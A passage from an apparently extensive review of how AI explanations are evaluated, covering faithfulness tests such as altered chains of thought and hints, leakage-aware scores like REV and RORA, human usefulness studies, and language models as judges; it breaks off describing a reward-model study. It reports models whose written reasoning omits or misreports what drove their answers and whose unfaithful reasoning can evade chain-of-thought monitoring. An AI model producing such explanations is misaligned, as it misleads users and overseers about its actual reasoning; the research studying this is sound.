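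In several of the other tests, researchers alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. For example, they might change a calculation to read 1 × 2 × 3 = 8. If the model still answers 6, the explanation fails because the answer didn't depend on the written calculation. But a model that has learned that 3! is 6 can correct the error, so an explanation can fail even if it originally described the model's reasoning well. These tests measure whether the answer depends on the written text, while the hint test measures whether the text leaves out a cause, so an explanation can pass either one and fail the other.

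To find out which tests are right, researchers need models whose reasons they know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create some. They gave one copy of a model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked if she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good test should give the first copy a higher score for the explanation about research than for the one about law.

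No test was reliably better than chance on all four tasks. The highest score came from Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, which picked out the right explanation 94% of the time for one model on a task about capital cities, but only 32% for the other model. Replacing the explanation with "..." gave similarly uneven scores on simple facts, 82% and 28%. Rewording the explanation was the most reliable test, but it beat chance in only five of eight comparisons.

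The word-insertion test scored 0%, and the prediction test never exceeded 8%. These scores are low partly because Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure. Both tests give only a pass or fail, so the two explanations often tie. The researchers had also written most of the explanations in advance, so neither explanation was likely to mention a randomly inserted word. The results support using graded scores instead of pass or fail, but they don't show that these two tests rate unfaithful explanations above faithful ones.

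The models' reasons weren't completely certain either. The main experiments put the false information in the prompt, and a check suggested that this often failed on the capital cities task, which makes the 94% hard to interpret.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two automatic measures of faithfulness, which disagreed on about half of the explanations. The first was the medical framework from Shailya and colleagues, which combines three scores. In the second, the model edited its explanation to support a different answer, then answered the question again with the edited explanation in view. The original explanation counted as faithful if the model switched to that different answer.

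Some of this disagreement comes from the different cutoffs. The researchers labelled only the top quarter of explanations as faithful on the first measure, but set no such limit on the second. If half the explanations counted as faithful on the second measure, and the two measures were unrelated, they would disagree half the time. Even so, a developer selecting faithful explanations would often choose different ones depending on the measure.

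Companies' claims about faithfulness are hard to compare. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different methods, while Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include results in its safety framework reports.

### Do faithful explanations score well on the other criteria?

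None of these studies rated the same explanations on all five criteria, so the evidence is indirect. Across models, faithfulness and other qualities often improve together. In Kalyvas and colleagues' study, larger models made edits that were both more faithful and closer to what people considered relevant, though this may be because larger models are better at both tasks. When the researchers changed only the instructions, one improved as the other got worse.

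*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) studied how quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, affects the model's explanations. Their quality fell by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%. The paper measured the quality of free-text explanations by their similarity to explanations written by people and by the number of errors another model found in them. In a separate study with 48 people, ratings of trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5%.

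But the declines didn't always occur together. Larger models preserved faithfulness better than smaller ones, but had only a limited advantage in preserving quality. No quantization method was consistently best for accuracy, quality and faithfulness. So a developer who checked only whether the explanations still read well could miss a loss of faithfulness.

Dhaini and colleagues tested whether more faithful explanations are more useful as worked examples in a prompt. They compared explanations written by people, by the tested model and by another language model. On most tasks other than mathematics, explanations from people or the other model helped more than the tested model's own. Choosing the tested model's most faithful explanations instead of random ones raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, with large gains and losses in individual cases.

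That small effect is weak evidence about the value of faithfulness. The researchers used questions that the model had initially got wrong, then had it write new explanations for the correct answers, so these explanations couldn't be accounts of its original decisions. The prompt needed a good argument for the right answer, and another model could supply one just as well.

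## Tests with readers: does the explanation carry enough information to help?

Researchers can measure information sufficiency by comparing how well a reader does a task with and without an explanation, instead of asking for ratings. The reader can be a trained model or a person, and the task is usually to find the right answer, not to predict what a model will say.

### When an explanation gives the answer away

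Suppose the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. One explanation is that he is a person and people can ride horses. Another is just "The answer is True." Readers of the second explanation will get the question right, but they won't learn why. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, call this label leakage. The explanation restates or paraphrases the answer, so a reader can copy it without following any argument.

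Earlier automatic tests compared how accurately a model answered with and without the explanation, so an explanation that simply leaked the answer, such as "The answer is True", scored very well. One of these tests, leakage-adjusted simulatability, is meant to correct for this by separately scoring explanations that reveal the answer by themselves and those that don't, then averaging the two scores. But the result is undefined if every explanation leaks. A complete argument also tends to reveal its conclusion, so the "leaking" group can contain good explanations as well as empty ones.

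Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with an empty one. They combine the question and answer into a statement that explains nothing. For example, "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and "refrigerator" become "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model learns to recover the answer from this statement alone, and another learns to recover it from the statement and the explanation together. The score is

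REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here y is the answer, r is the explanation and b is the empty statement. The two models assign probabilities g and g′ to the answer.

The statement contains the answer, but the models don't see the question separately, so they have to work out which part of the statement is the answer. Suppose that the first model gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5. Using natural logarithms and invented probabilities, three explanations might score as follows:

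- An explanation that cold slows spoilage raises the probability to 0.8, so REV is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47.
- A second restatement leaves it at 0.5, so REV is 0.
- An argument for keeping mushrooms somewhere else lowers it to 0.3, so REV is −0.51.

Crowd workers' explanations averaged 0.79 in ECQA but only 0.24 in CoS-E. The low CoS-E score fits people's low ratings of that dataset. The average for e-SNLI was 0.08, because many of its explanations follow a template such as "A implies B" and give no reason.

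REV also gives high scores to informative explanations that support wrong answers. Chen and colleagues scored the chain-of-thought explanations that GPT-3 and LaMDA, an older Google model, gave for their answers to everyday questions. LaMDA answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-3 (59% against 77%) but had a higher average REV score (0.99 against 0.92). The score doesn't account for whether the facts in an explanation are true, either.

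### Training a reader to ignore the leak

REV has trouble with yes-or-no questions. The statement "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already suggests that the answer is "true", which leaves little for an explanation to add. Jiang and colleagues instead train a reader that can't benefit from leaks:

1. A small, simple model learns to guess the answer from the explanation alone. It is too simple to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are probably giveaways.
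2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer in turn and leaves the rest of the explanation alone.
3. The reader trains on all the versions, with a penalty if what it learns works better on some versions than on others. This discourages it from using the rewritten words, which point to different answers in different versions.

The RORA score measures how much the explanation raises this reader's log probability for the answer, compared with a reader that sees only the question. The table shows average scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. People also rated the models' explanations from −1 (doesn't support the answer) to 3 (adds enough new information).

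| Explanation | RORA | Same test without leak removal | REV | People's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts written by people | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.04 | – |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.15 | – |
| Question and answer restated | 0.04 | 0.51 | −0.01 | – |
| The answer alone | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.15 | – |
| GPT-4's | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.07 | 2.69 |
| GPT-3.5's | 0.25 | 0.41 | −0.08 | 2.32 |
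| Llama 2 7B's | 0.10 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Flan-T5 Large's | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.39 |

A reader that starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question can raise the log-probability of the correct answer by at most log 2, or 0.69. Being told the answer provides almost all of that gain without leak removal, but almost none with it. With leak removal, adding the answer to a good set of facts also makes no difference. REV gives its highest scores to explanations that reveal the answer outright, and it scores Flan-T5's explanations higher than GPT-4's.

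For individual explanations, RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with people's ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. That is a clear improvement but still too weak for judging a single explanation.

It is hard to remove leaks without removing parts of the argument. In "Sea turtles have flippers, so they cannot hold a racket", the word "cannot" reveals the answer but is also part of the conclusion of a sound argument. Jiang and colleagues say that the rewriting model usually restores a word unless the word is strongly tied to one answer, which limits how much of the argument is lost. But "cannot" is probably strongly tied to "no" in most yes-or-no questions.

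### Sufficient words and sufficient steps

For highlights, researchers usually measure sufficiency by how much confidence the answering model loses when it is given only the marked words. A smaller loss is better. Suppose a model is 92% confident that the two sentences about the race dog contradict each other, and 88% confident when given only "track" and "yard". The loss is 4 percentage points, so the highlight is nearly sufficient.

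This tests whether the marked words are enough for the model, not for a person, so researchers usually treat it as a test of faithfulness. The words "track" and "yard" could pass this test even if a person couldn't see why they matter.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, apply a similar idea to the steps of free-text explanations. They had three large Qwen models explain whether each of 316,000 fact-checked claims was real or fake. These explanations often have more than ten steps, such as checking the claim's source or scientific plausibility. They measured each step's contribution by deleting it and recording how much a small model's log probability for the label fell.

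In explanations that reached the right label, about 43% of the steps had a negative contribution, meaning the small model was more confident without them. Wang and colleagues conclude that many steps are useless or harmful. But the figure was almost the same (42%) in explanations that reached the wrong label, and most contributions were close to zero, so many of the negative values may be noise. Deleting steps one at a time also undervalues repeated evidence, because if two steps make the same point, deleting either one changes little.

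They also looked for the smallest set of steps that would support the label about as well as the whole explanation. Only 13% of the correct explanations had such a set of four steps or fewer. The published formula is stricter than it looks, though. It multiplies a negative log probability by 0.99, so the selected steps have to support the label slightly better than the whole explanation does. If the full explanation gives the label a probability of 0.900, the selected steps have to reach about 0.901.

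The researchers then chose 200,000 explanations for training small models. Part of their score, which they call "sufficiency", is higher when an explanation's steps contribute a lot on average, and lower when its three best steps are enough by themselves, because the others may be padding. This works more like a measure of minimality.

A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 83% accuracy across four test sets after training on the selected explanations, compared with 76% after training on 598,000 explanations chosen only for having the right label. Less padded explanations can therefore be better for teaching a small model, but this result doesn't measure how many steps a person would need to believe that a claim is fake.

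### Do explanations help people find the answer?

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people a question, showed them a model's explanation of its own answer, and then asked the question again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. They called an explanation "useful" if the majority answer changed from wrong to right, "not useful" if it was wrong afterwards, and "unsure" if it was right both times.

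On StrategyQA, 18% of the explanations were useful, 35% were not useful and 47% fell into the "unsure" category. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, only 15% were useful and 55% were not. Joshi and colleagues say that many of the "not useful" explanations misled people, but the category also includes cases where people were wrong before and stayed wrong. The share of useful explanations may also be too high, since people guessing on a yes-or-no question might have switched to the right answer anyway.

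A more accurate model didn't necessarily write more helpful explanations. On StrategyQA, T5-Large answered 67% of the questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 60%. But people got 74% right after reading GPT-3's explanations, and only 56% after reading T5-Large's. How closely an explanation resembled one written by a person was also almost unrelated to how much it helped.

One "useful" explanation addressed whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It dated the start of that movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and Capone's birth to 1888 instead of 1899. Readers still changed their answer to "yes", the correct one. An explanation can therefore help someone reach the right answer even if it fails on factuality.

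Joshi and colleagues also had people judge whether each explanation had each of eight properties, and modelled how these properties related to whether people answered correctly after reading it. The table gives the log odds of a right answer, where higher is better and 0 is an even chance.

| Property | Log odds if present | Log odds if absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No redundant information | −0.54 | −0.71 |
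| Factually valid | −0.55 | −0.70 |
| Grammatical | −0.57 | −0.69 |
| Contrasts the possible answers | −0.61 | −0.64 |
| Leaks the answer | −0.62 | −0.64 |
| Supports the model's answer | −0.63 | −0.62 |
| No irrelevant inventions | −0.67 | −0.59 |
| Adds new information | −0.71 | −0.54 |

All the differences are small. The largest, 0.17, multiplies the odds of a right answer by only about 1.2. The paper's abstract lists novelty among the properties that go with usefulness, but here people did slightly worse when the explanation added new information. Raters agreed poorly about the properties, with an average alpha between 0.17 and 0.27 depending on who wrote the explanations, so the analysis could easily miss a real effect. The analysis gives no good reason to substitute any one criterion for testing whether explanations help people.

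Among pairs of properties, the combination of being grammatical and leaking the answer was associated with the largest increase in success. Label leakage is therefore a problem with human readers too, because someone who is told the answer and believes it will count as having been helped.

A better test is to ask a related question that has a different answer. One StrategyQA question is whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland. It would, because the Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland covers 85. Joshi and colleagues then ask whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. A reader who learned the two areas can answer both questions, while a reader who learned only "yes" will probably get the second one wrong.

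Useful explanations generally helped people answer related questions, and "not useful" ones often made them less accurate. Joshi and colleagues built an automatic score by replacing the people with language models. The score's association with usefulness to people was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the answering model's accuracy. Using the score as a training reward for T5-Large raised the share of useful explanations only from 15% to 17%, and the model's accuracy fell by 2 percentage points.

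### Explaining the mistake a reader is likely to make

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested whether people learn more from an explanation that addresses their probable mistake. They analysed data from 628 participants, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Each participant made 5 choices alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then 5 more alone.

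One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. The one-sided explanation is that pilates suits her fitness, her goals and her preference for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out what the two exercises have in common, in line with Peter Lipton's Difference Condition.

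A model trained on other people's choices predicted the likely mistake. In another condition, participants chose first, and the explanation compared the AI's suggestion with their own choice. The table gives averages, adjusted for how well people did at the start.

| Condition | Correct during the 14 tasks (%) | Followed wrong suggestions (%) | Correct later, without AI (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
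| No AI | 31 | – | 32 |
| One-sided explanation | 58 | 58 | 39 |
| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 56 | 58 | 47 |
| Contrast with the person's own choice | 57 | 59 | 43 |

The difference between 47% and 39% is statistically significant but amounts to only 0.4 of a question out of five. Contrast had no clear effect on accuracy while people had the AI's help, so measuring only assisted accuracy would have missed the benefit.

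The foil may need to be one that readers would consider. In the remaining condition, the explanations used the same contrastive format but compared the AI's suggestion with a randomly chosen exercise. Participants later got 41% right, hardly more than with one-sided explanations. However, the difference between the random and predicted foils could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only in the groups with AI, which would have raised those groups' averages. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation in the same way. They also tested people immediately afterwards, so the study can't show whether the learning lasted.

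How competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they learned, so asking readers whether an explanation taught them something would not have identified the best one.

Contrastive explanations didn't help people avoid bad advice either. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on 4 of the 14 tasks. On those tasks the alternative exercise was wrong too, so a contrastive explanation compared two poor choices and gave reasons for choosing one of them. Contrastive explanations might reduce overreliance more if the alternative were sometimes the right answer.

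### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can also give readers plenty of information and leave them worse off. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult two-option questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. For every question, ChatGPT had written one paragraph explaining the right answer and another explaining the wrong one. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

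| Theta's response | Agreed without explanation (%) | Agreed with explanation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, no sources | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Right, with sources | 73.4 | 79.9 |
| Wrong, no sources | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Wrong, with sources | 68.2 | 76.9 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Without sources, explanations still raised overall accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%, because the gain on right answers was larger than the loss on wrong ones. An average improvement can therefore hide the harm done by explanations of wrong answers.

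When explanations came without sources, people rated them almost equally well justified for right and wrong answers (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7). An explanation of a wrong answer also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question (28%, compared with 65% without an explanation). A reader's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation was sufficient.

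Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. By those figures Brazil's share is about half, so the explanation contained enough information to disprove its own answer. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues didn't assign these contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

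### Enough for one reader, padding for another

All these tests measure what an explanation does for a particular reader. Jiang and colleagues repeated their StrategyQA test with DeBERTa, a different language model, as the reader. The score for the facts written by people rose from 0.12 to 0.38, although the explanations hadn't changed. The score for Llama 2's explanations more than doubled. Scores from different model readers therefore aren't comparable, and a low score may mean the reader couldn't use the information.

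Readers also differ in what they already know. For 47% of the StrategyQA explanations in Joshi and colleagues' study, the majority of readers was right both before and after reading the explanation. By this measure, those readers didn't need it, but someone who had never heard of the Harlem Renaissance might have needed more information than it gave.

For the same reason, a before-and-after test would not work well on ACORN. Most adults already know that snoring wakes people, so even a good explanation could hardly improve their answers. Joshi and colleagues avoided everyday questions partly because people already answered them better than models did. To test explanations for such questions, researchers would need readers who lack the knowledge, such as children, or a measure other than accuracy.

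Minimality depends on the reader in the same way. Cutting the fact that pilates takes place indoors would improve the explanation for someone considering resistance training, which also takes place indoors. But the cut would leave someone about to suggest that Natalie take up cycling without an adequate reason, because the indoor setting could be the most important fact for them.

Evaluations of information sufficiency and minimality have to specify the reader and what that reader is likely to believe already. If the standard is just "enough information," each rater will imagine a different reader. Raters could apply a more specific standard, such as "enough for an adult who knows the options but not the answer."

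### Helping the reader without describing the model

None of these tests shows whether an explanation is faithful. Kim and colleagues say they study explanations of why an answer is correct, which need not describe why a model gave it. In their experiment, the explanations couldn't have described Theta's reasons, because Theta didn't exist and ChatGPT generated arguments for answers the researchers had assigned.

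Buçinca and colleagues' experiment shows that people can learn about a subject from an explanation that misreports the system. When their simulated AI was supposed to be wrong, it suggested the exercise that the model of ordinary people's choices ranked highest, but the explanation still compared the exercises using weights learned from an exercise expert. A participant could learn something true about pilates from this explanation, but a developer using it to find out why the system made a bad suggestion would be examining the wrong weights.

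## Language models as judges of explanations

ACORN needed 140,000 human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. Many researchers now ask a language model to rate explanations instead. Its scores are useful only if they broadly agree with careful human ratings, change when the quality of the explanation changes, and measure the requested criterion instead of a general impression. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges based on measurement theory, calls this last property "discriminant validity".

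### Asking for a score

The simplest prompt is a questionnaire. Brassard's basic version gives the model the question, the answer options and the explanation, then lists eight items such as "Any unnecessary information? (no, yes)". A longer version repeats the guidelines that ACORN's raters received word for word. Most models' ratings agreed best with people's ratings when the models were given the longer version and answered all eight items in one reply.

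Other researchers ask the model about one criterion at a time. The prompt from Kartáč and colleagues defines the criterion, instructs the model to judge only that, and requires it to identify at least one error if it gives less than full marks. In one example, a model gave an answer about a character's mission in a story 3 out of 5 for conciseness. The errors it identified were the opening words "According to the summary provided" and a later sentence that repeated the mission. A person can check whether these are errors, which isn't possible with a bare score.

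*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate judgments in its main tests, to reduce halo effects. ACORN's models matched human ratings more closely when they answered all the questions together, but the human raters had also answered all eight together. If a good first impression raised all of a person's ratings, a model with the same tendency would match that person more closely. The prompt that best reproduces human ratings may therefore not best measure each criterion.

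### ACORN's three tests

The published version of *Acorn* compares models with five human raters in two ways. The first test replaces one of the five people's ratings, chosen at random, with the model's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha to see how agreement among the raters changes. The second compares the model's ratings with the majority vote of all five people. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the first test and the best result among 13 models on the second.

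| Question | Alpha, five people | Alpha, four people and GPT-4o | Best Spearman correlation with the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive? | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.95 (GPT-4) |
| Which answer does it support? | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 (GPT-4) |
| Related to the question? | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.78 (GPT-4) |
| Overall rating | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 (GPT-4o) |
| New information | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 (GPT-4o) |
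| Factual? | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.69 (GPT-4o) |
| Well-written? | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.63 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Unnecessary information? | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.54 (Mixtral 8x22B) |

GPT-4o slightly raised agreement on six of the eight questions. Any rater who usually sides with the majority will raise agreement, so this doesn't make GPT-4o a better rater than a person. The test can show that a judge isn't an outlier, but not that its ratings are right.

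Disagreement among people doesn't fully explain the poor result for unnecessary information, because people agreed about as little on factuality and new information, where the best models reached about 0.7. The 0.90 for label support also calls for some caution. A rank correlation treats the answers as if they had an order, so confusing (a) with (e) counts as a bigger mistake than confusing (a) with (b).

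The first version of *Acorn* reported that replacing a human rater with a language model lowered agreement more often than not. Of the four models it tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini), only GPT-4 mostly maintained agreement. The published version shows the same pattern for those four, and its more positive result comes from newer models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Both versions advise against replacing human raters completely.

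The last test adds a model to a small panel. Two people plus a model had a correlation of 0.83 with the full panel's majority vote, compared with 0.89 for three people (0.86 in the first version). Adding a model raised the correlation by about 0.02 for two people but lowered it slightly for three.

This comparison favours people, however. The three people also belong to the full panel, so their votes helped decide the majority they are compared with, while the model's vote did not. A fairer test would compare both panels with raters who belonged to neither. The slight loss with three people may also come partly from ties. Adding a model to three people makes ties possible on yes-or-no questions, and ACORN settles ties in favour of the better rating.

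### What agreement can hide

A language model can rank explanations much as people do and still be too strict or too lenient. Brassard found that GPT-4o marked 33% of ACORN's explanations as containing unnecessary information, compared with 17% for the human majority. Similar averages can also hide disagreement. GPT-4o's mean overall rating was 3.03 stars and people's was 3.07, but its ratings of individual explanations differed from people's by about half a star on average.

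*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, found the same problem with newer judges. The correlations between their scores and human scores fell in a narrow range, from 0.47 to 0.56, but differences in severity between the judges were the largest effect in the study.

Brassard tried to correct a model's overly harsh ratings by showing it explanations that a particular person had rated. With more examples, the model's bias grew far beyond that person's. After 200 examples from a lenient rater, the model gave five stars to an incoherent explanation about cleaning that ended "Work is used for dirty house," though the rater had given it one star.

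Newer judges still have difficulty assessing brevity. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three models and 12 people judged 24 explanations of software failures. The models and people mostly agreed about whether the explanations identified causes and suggested useful actions, but the models passed about 90% of the explanations on brevity, while people passed only 58%. GPT-4o was too strict about unnecessary information in ACORN, whereas these models were too lenient, so no single correction will work for every judge.

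This matters for *Rubrik's Cube*, where a lack of conciseness was the main fault in models' explanations. Two experts and GPT-4o applied the rubric to 920 explanations, and GPT-4o then evaluated another 4,140 alone. The finding about conciseness is an average across all three evaluators, so it doesn't depend only on GPT-4o. But the evidence for relying on GPT-4o is mixed. On a custom measure, it agreed with the experts almost as closely as they agreed with each other (0.84 compared with 0.86 for the type of explanation). However, most explanations were of one type, and models tended to choose that type anyway. A second measure, designed to account for this, gave only 0.48.

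People and models can also share a bias. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that both rated longer explanations higher, with correlations between length and rating of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. If people reward length for its own sake, a model that does the same will agree with them more. The models also agreed with each other more than people did. Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all be making the same mistake.

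### Does the score change when it should?

A more direct test is to change one quality of an explanation and see which scores change. In the experiment with 540 edited pairs, Brassard also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate both versions of each explanation. Even with the full guidelines for human raters, GPT-4 changed its writing rating in only 33% of the pairs where the edit improved the writing, and its factuality rating in 61% of the pairs where the edit made the facts false.

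Adding irrelevant sentences changed GPT-4's rating of the writing in 49% of pairs, more often than improving the writing did. Some of these rating changes may be reasonable, because irrelevant sentences can make a text less coherent. People also stopped calling the explanation about coffee well written after the edit.

Brassard concludes that GPT-4 is less sensitive than people. But the experiment kept only the edits that people had noticed, and a new group of people would probably have missed some.

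Newer judges still have trouble noticing missing information. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step, and deleted up to 70% of the middle steps of each. They then asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini to rate each solution's completeness from 0 to 4. Even with 70% of the middle steps deleted, the average rating stayed around 3.

The judges were better at spotting a bad step than a missing one. When Mittal and Arike replaced a step with one that didn't follow, the judges caught 83% to 95% of the replacements, though they also rejected 10% to 30% of correct steps. The judges may overlook missing steps because a model that can do the maths can fill them in itself. If so, its ratings show whether a solution is complete enough for the model, but a student might need much more detail.

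A judge's ratings should also stay the same when only the wording of the prompt changes. Brassard tested this by counting how many of GPT-3.5's labels differed from those it gave with the basic prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Labels that changed (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Add three nonsense criteria, such as "quibberfluff" | 7.4 |
| Paraphrase a few phrases | 8.4 |
| Use wordier instructions | 10.3 |
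| Repeat the instructions with every example | 13.0 |
| Put the criteria in a different order | 13.7 |
| Put the instructions after the explanation | 18.3 |

The overall star rating was the least stable, changing 31% of the time on average, while the relevance rating changed only 3%. The star rating has five levels, so it has more room to change. Averaging the ratings from several prompts did not improve agreement with human ratings. GPT-3.5 is an old model and current ones may be more stable, but researchers can easily repeat this test on any judge they plan to use.

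### Do judges keep the criteria apart?

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for different criteria were much more alike than people's. To find out why, they took 1,000 good texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data) and damaged each one in 18 ways. Each change was meant to make the text worse on one criterion and on any broader criterion that includes it.

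One summary is about Josh, who wants to buy a tablet. His friend Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple, and Josh will call him after work. Hu and colleagues misspelled words to damage the grammar, deleted the sentence about the call to damage informativeness, and contradicted the source by writing that Brian thinks Apple is the best brand. Forty people checked a sample to confirm which criteria each change should affect.

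The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Change | Grammar | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness | No contradictions | No unsupported additions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspell words | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Delete a sentence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 | -0.02 |
| Add unsupported details | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
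| Contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 | 3.41 |

Contradicting the source lowered the judge's grammar score by 2.78 points out of a possible 4, although the new sentences were grammatical. Deleting a sentence hardly affected any score, including the one for informativeness. A judge like this would mark an explanation down on every criterion for contradicting the source, but would hardly lower its scores for leaving something out.

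When a text was damaged on one criterion, GPT-4 changed its score for that criterion more than GPT-3.5 did, but it was worse at keeping its other scores unchanged. GPT-4's scores still matched human scores better on a standard set of summaries, with an average correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.52 for GPT-3.5. Closer agreement with people therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge is better at separating the criteria.

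More detailed definitions helped little, apparently because the models relied mainly on the name of the criterion. Telling them to consider only that criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Definitions did matter for uncommon names such as "non-hallucination". The reliance on names is a problem for criteria like fluency and informativeness, which researchers define in many different ways. Someone with an unusual definition might do better to give the criterion an uncommon name.

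Human raters also show halo effects. *LLM Judges as Raters* found no convincing evidence that any model had a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human rater of the same essays, but it leaves the question open.

Recent judges can separate some questions about an explanation well. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models rated explanations of why a request was denied when there was more than one reason. Suppose someone is refused a loan because of low income and late payments, and the explanation mentions only income. The reason given is true, but earning more wouldn't be enough to get the loan.

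The study measured how well each rating identified explanations that would work if someone acted on them. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a perfect score is 1. When asked whether acting on the explanation would succeed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.92 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.67. When asked whether the reasons were correct, all three scored between 0.56 and 0.62. They rated at least 84% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, which may be fair, since an incomplete list of reasons can still be true. Asking directly about a particular purpose is therefore a better way to find out whether an explanation is sufficient for it.

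Even so, asking one question affected Luna's answer to another. Its rating of general quality scored 0.94 when it came after the question about acting on the explanation, but 0.89 when general quality was the only question.

### What a judge can and cannot see

A language model judge is normally given the question, the answer and the explanation, which let it check label support. If it also has the source document, it can check source consistency. The main obstacle to judging faithfulness is that the judge, like a human rater, can't observe how the model being evaluated reached its answer, and using a better model as the judge won't change that.

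Mittal and Arike use "faithfulness" to mean that each step follows from the earlier ones and no essential step is missing. A judge can check this from the text, but it doesn't establish whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that copied the answer and then wrote out a flawless solution would still get full marks.

A judge can also help with tests on models. If researchers know that a hint changed a model's answer, the judge only has to read the explanation and decide whether it acknowledges the hint. Judges still make mistakes on this task. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* checked two judges against human labels and found that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, was right 80% of the time. But only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These figures imply that about one in six or seven explanations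 acknowledged the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 85% of the time. GPT-4o was right 87% of the time, and 80% of the acknowledgements it reported were real.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares LLM judges with methods that alter the input or use the model's own probabilities, and checks all of them against human labels of individual chains of thought. Agreement with those labels is evidence about faithfulness only if the annotators knew something about how the model reached its answer. If they judged from the text alone, they were missing the same information as an LLM judge.

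Judges' explanations of their own scores have this problem too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* notes that studies of these explanations have looked at qualities such as coherence and consistency, but not faithfulness. A judge's objection to the phrase "According to the summary provided" may be good editing advice but not reveal why the judge gave the answer 3 out of 5.

### Training a model on a judge's scores

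Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, an automatic judge that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Zachary Lipton had warned that explanations optimised to satisfy people could become misleading. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested whether reward models have this effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

In one task, Llama solved maths problems from a prompt that included the solution and an instruction not to use it. In the other, it chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's job, such as toolmaker, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes. To measure how much Llama relied on the forbidden information, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the job with a neutral word such as "person", and compared the answers.

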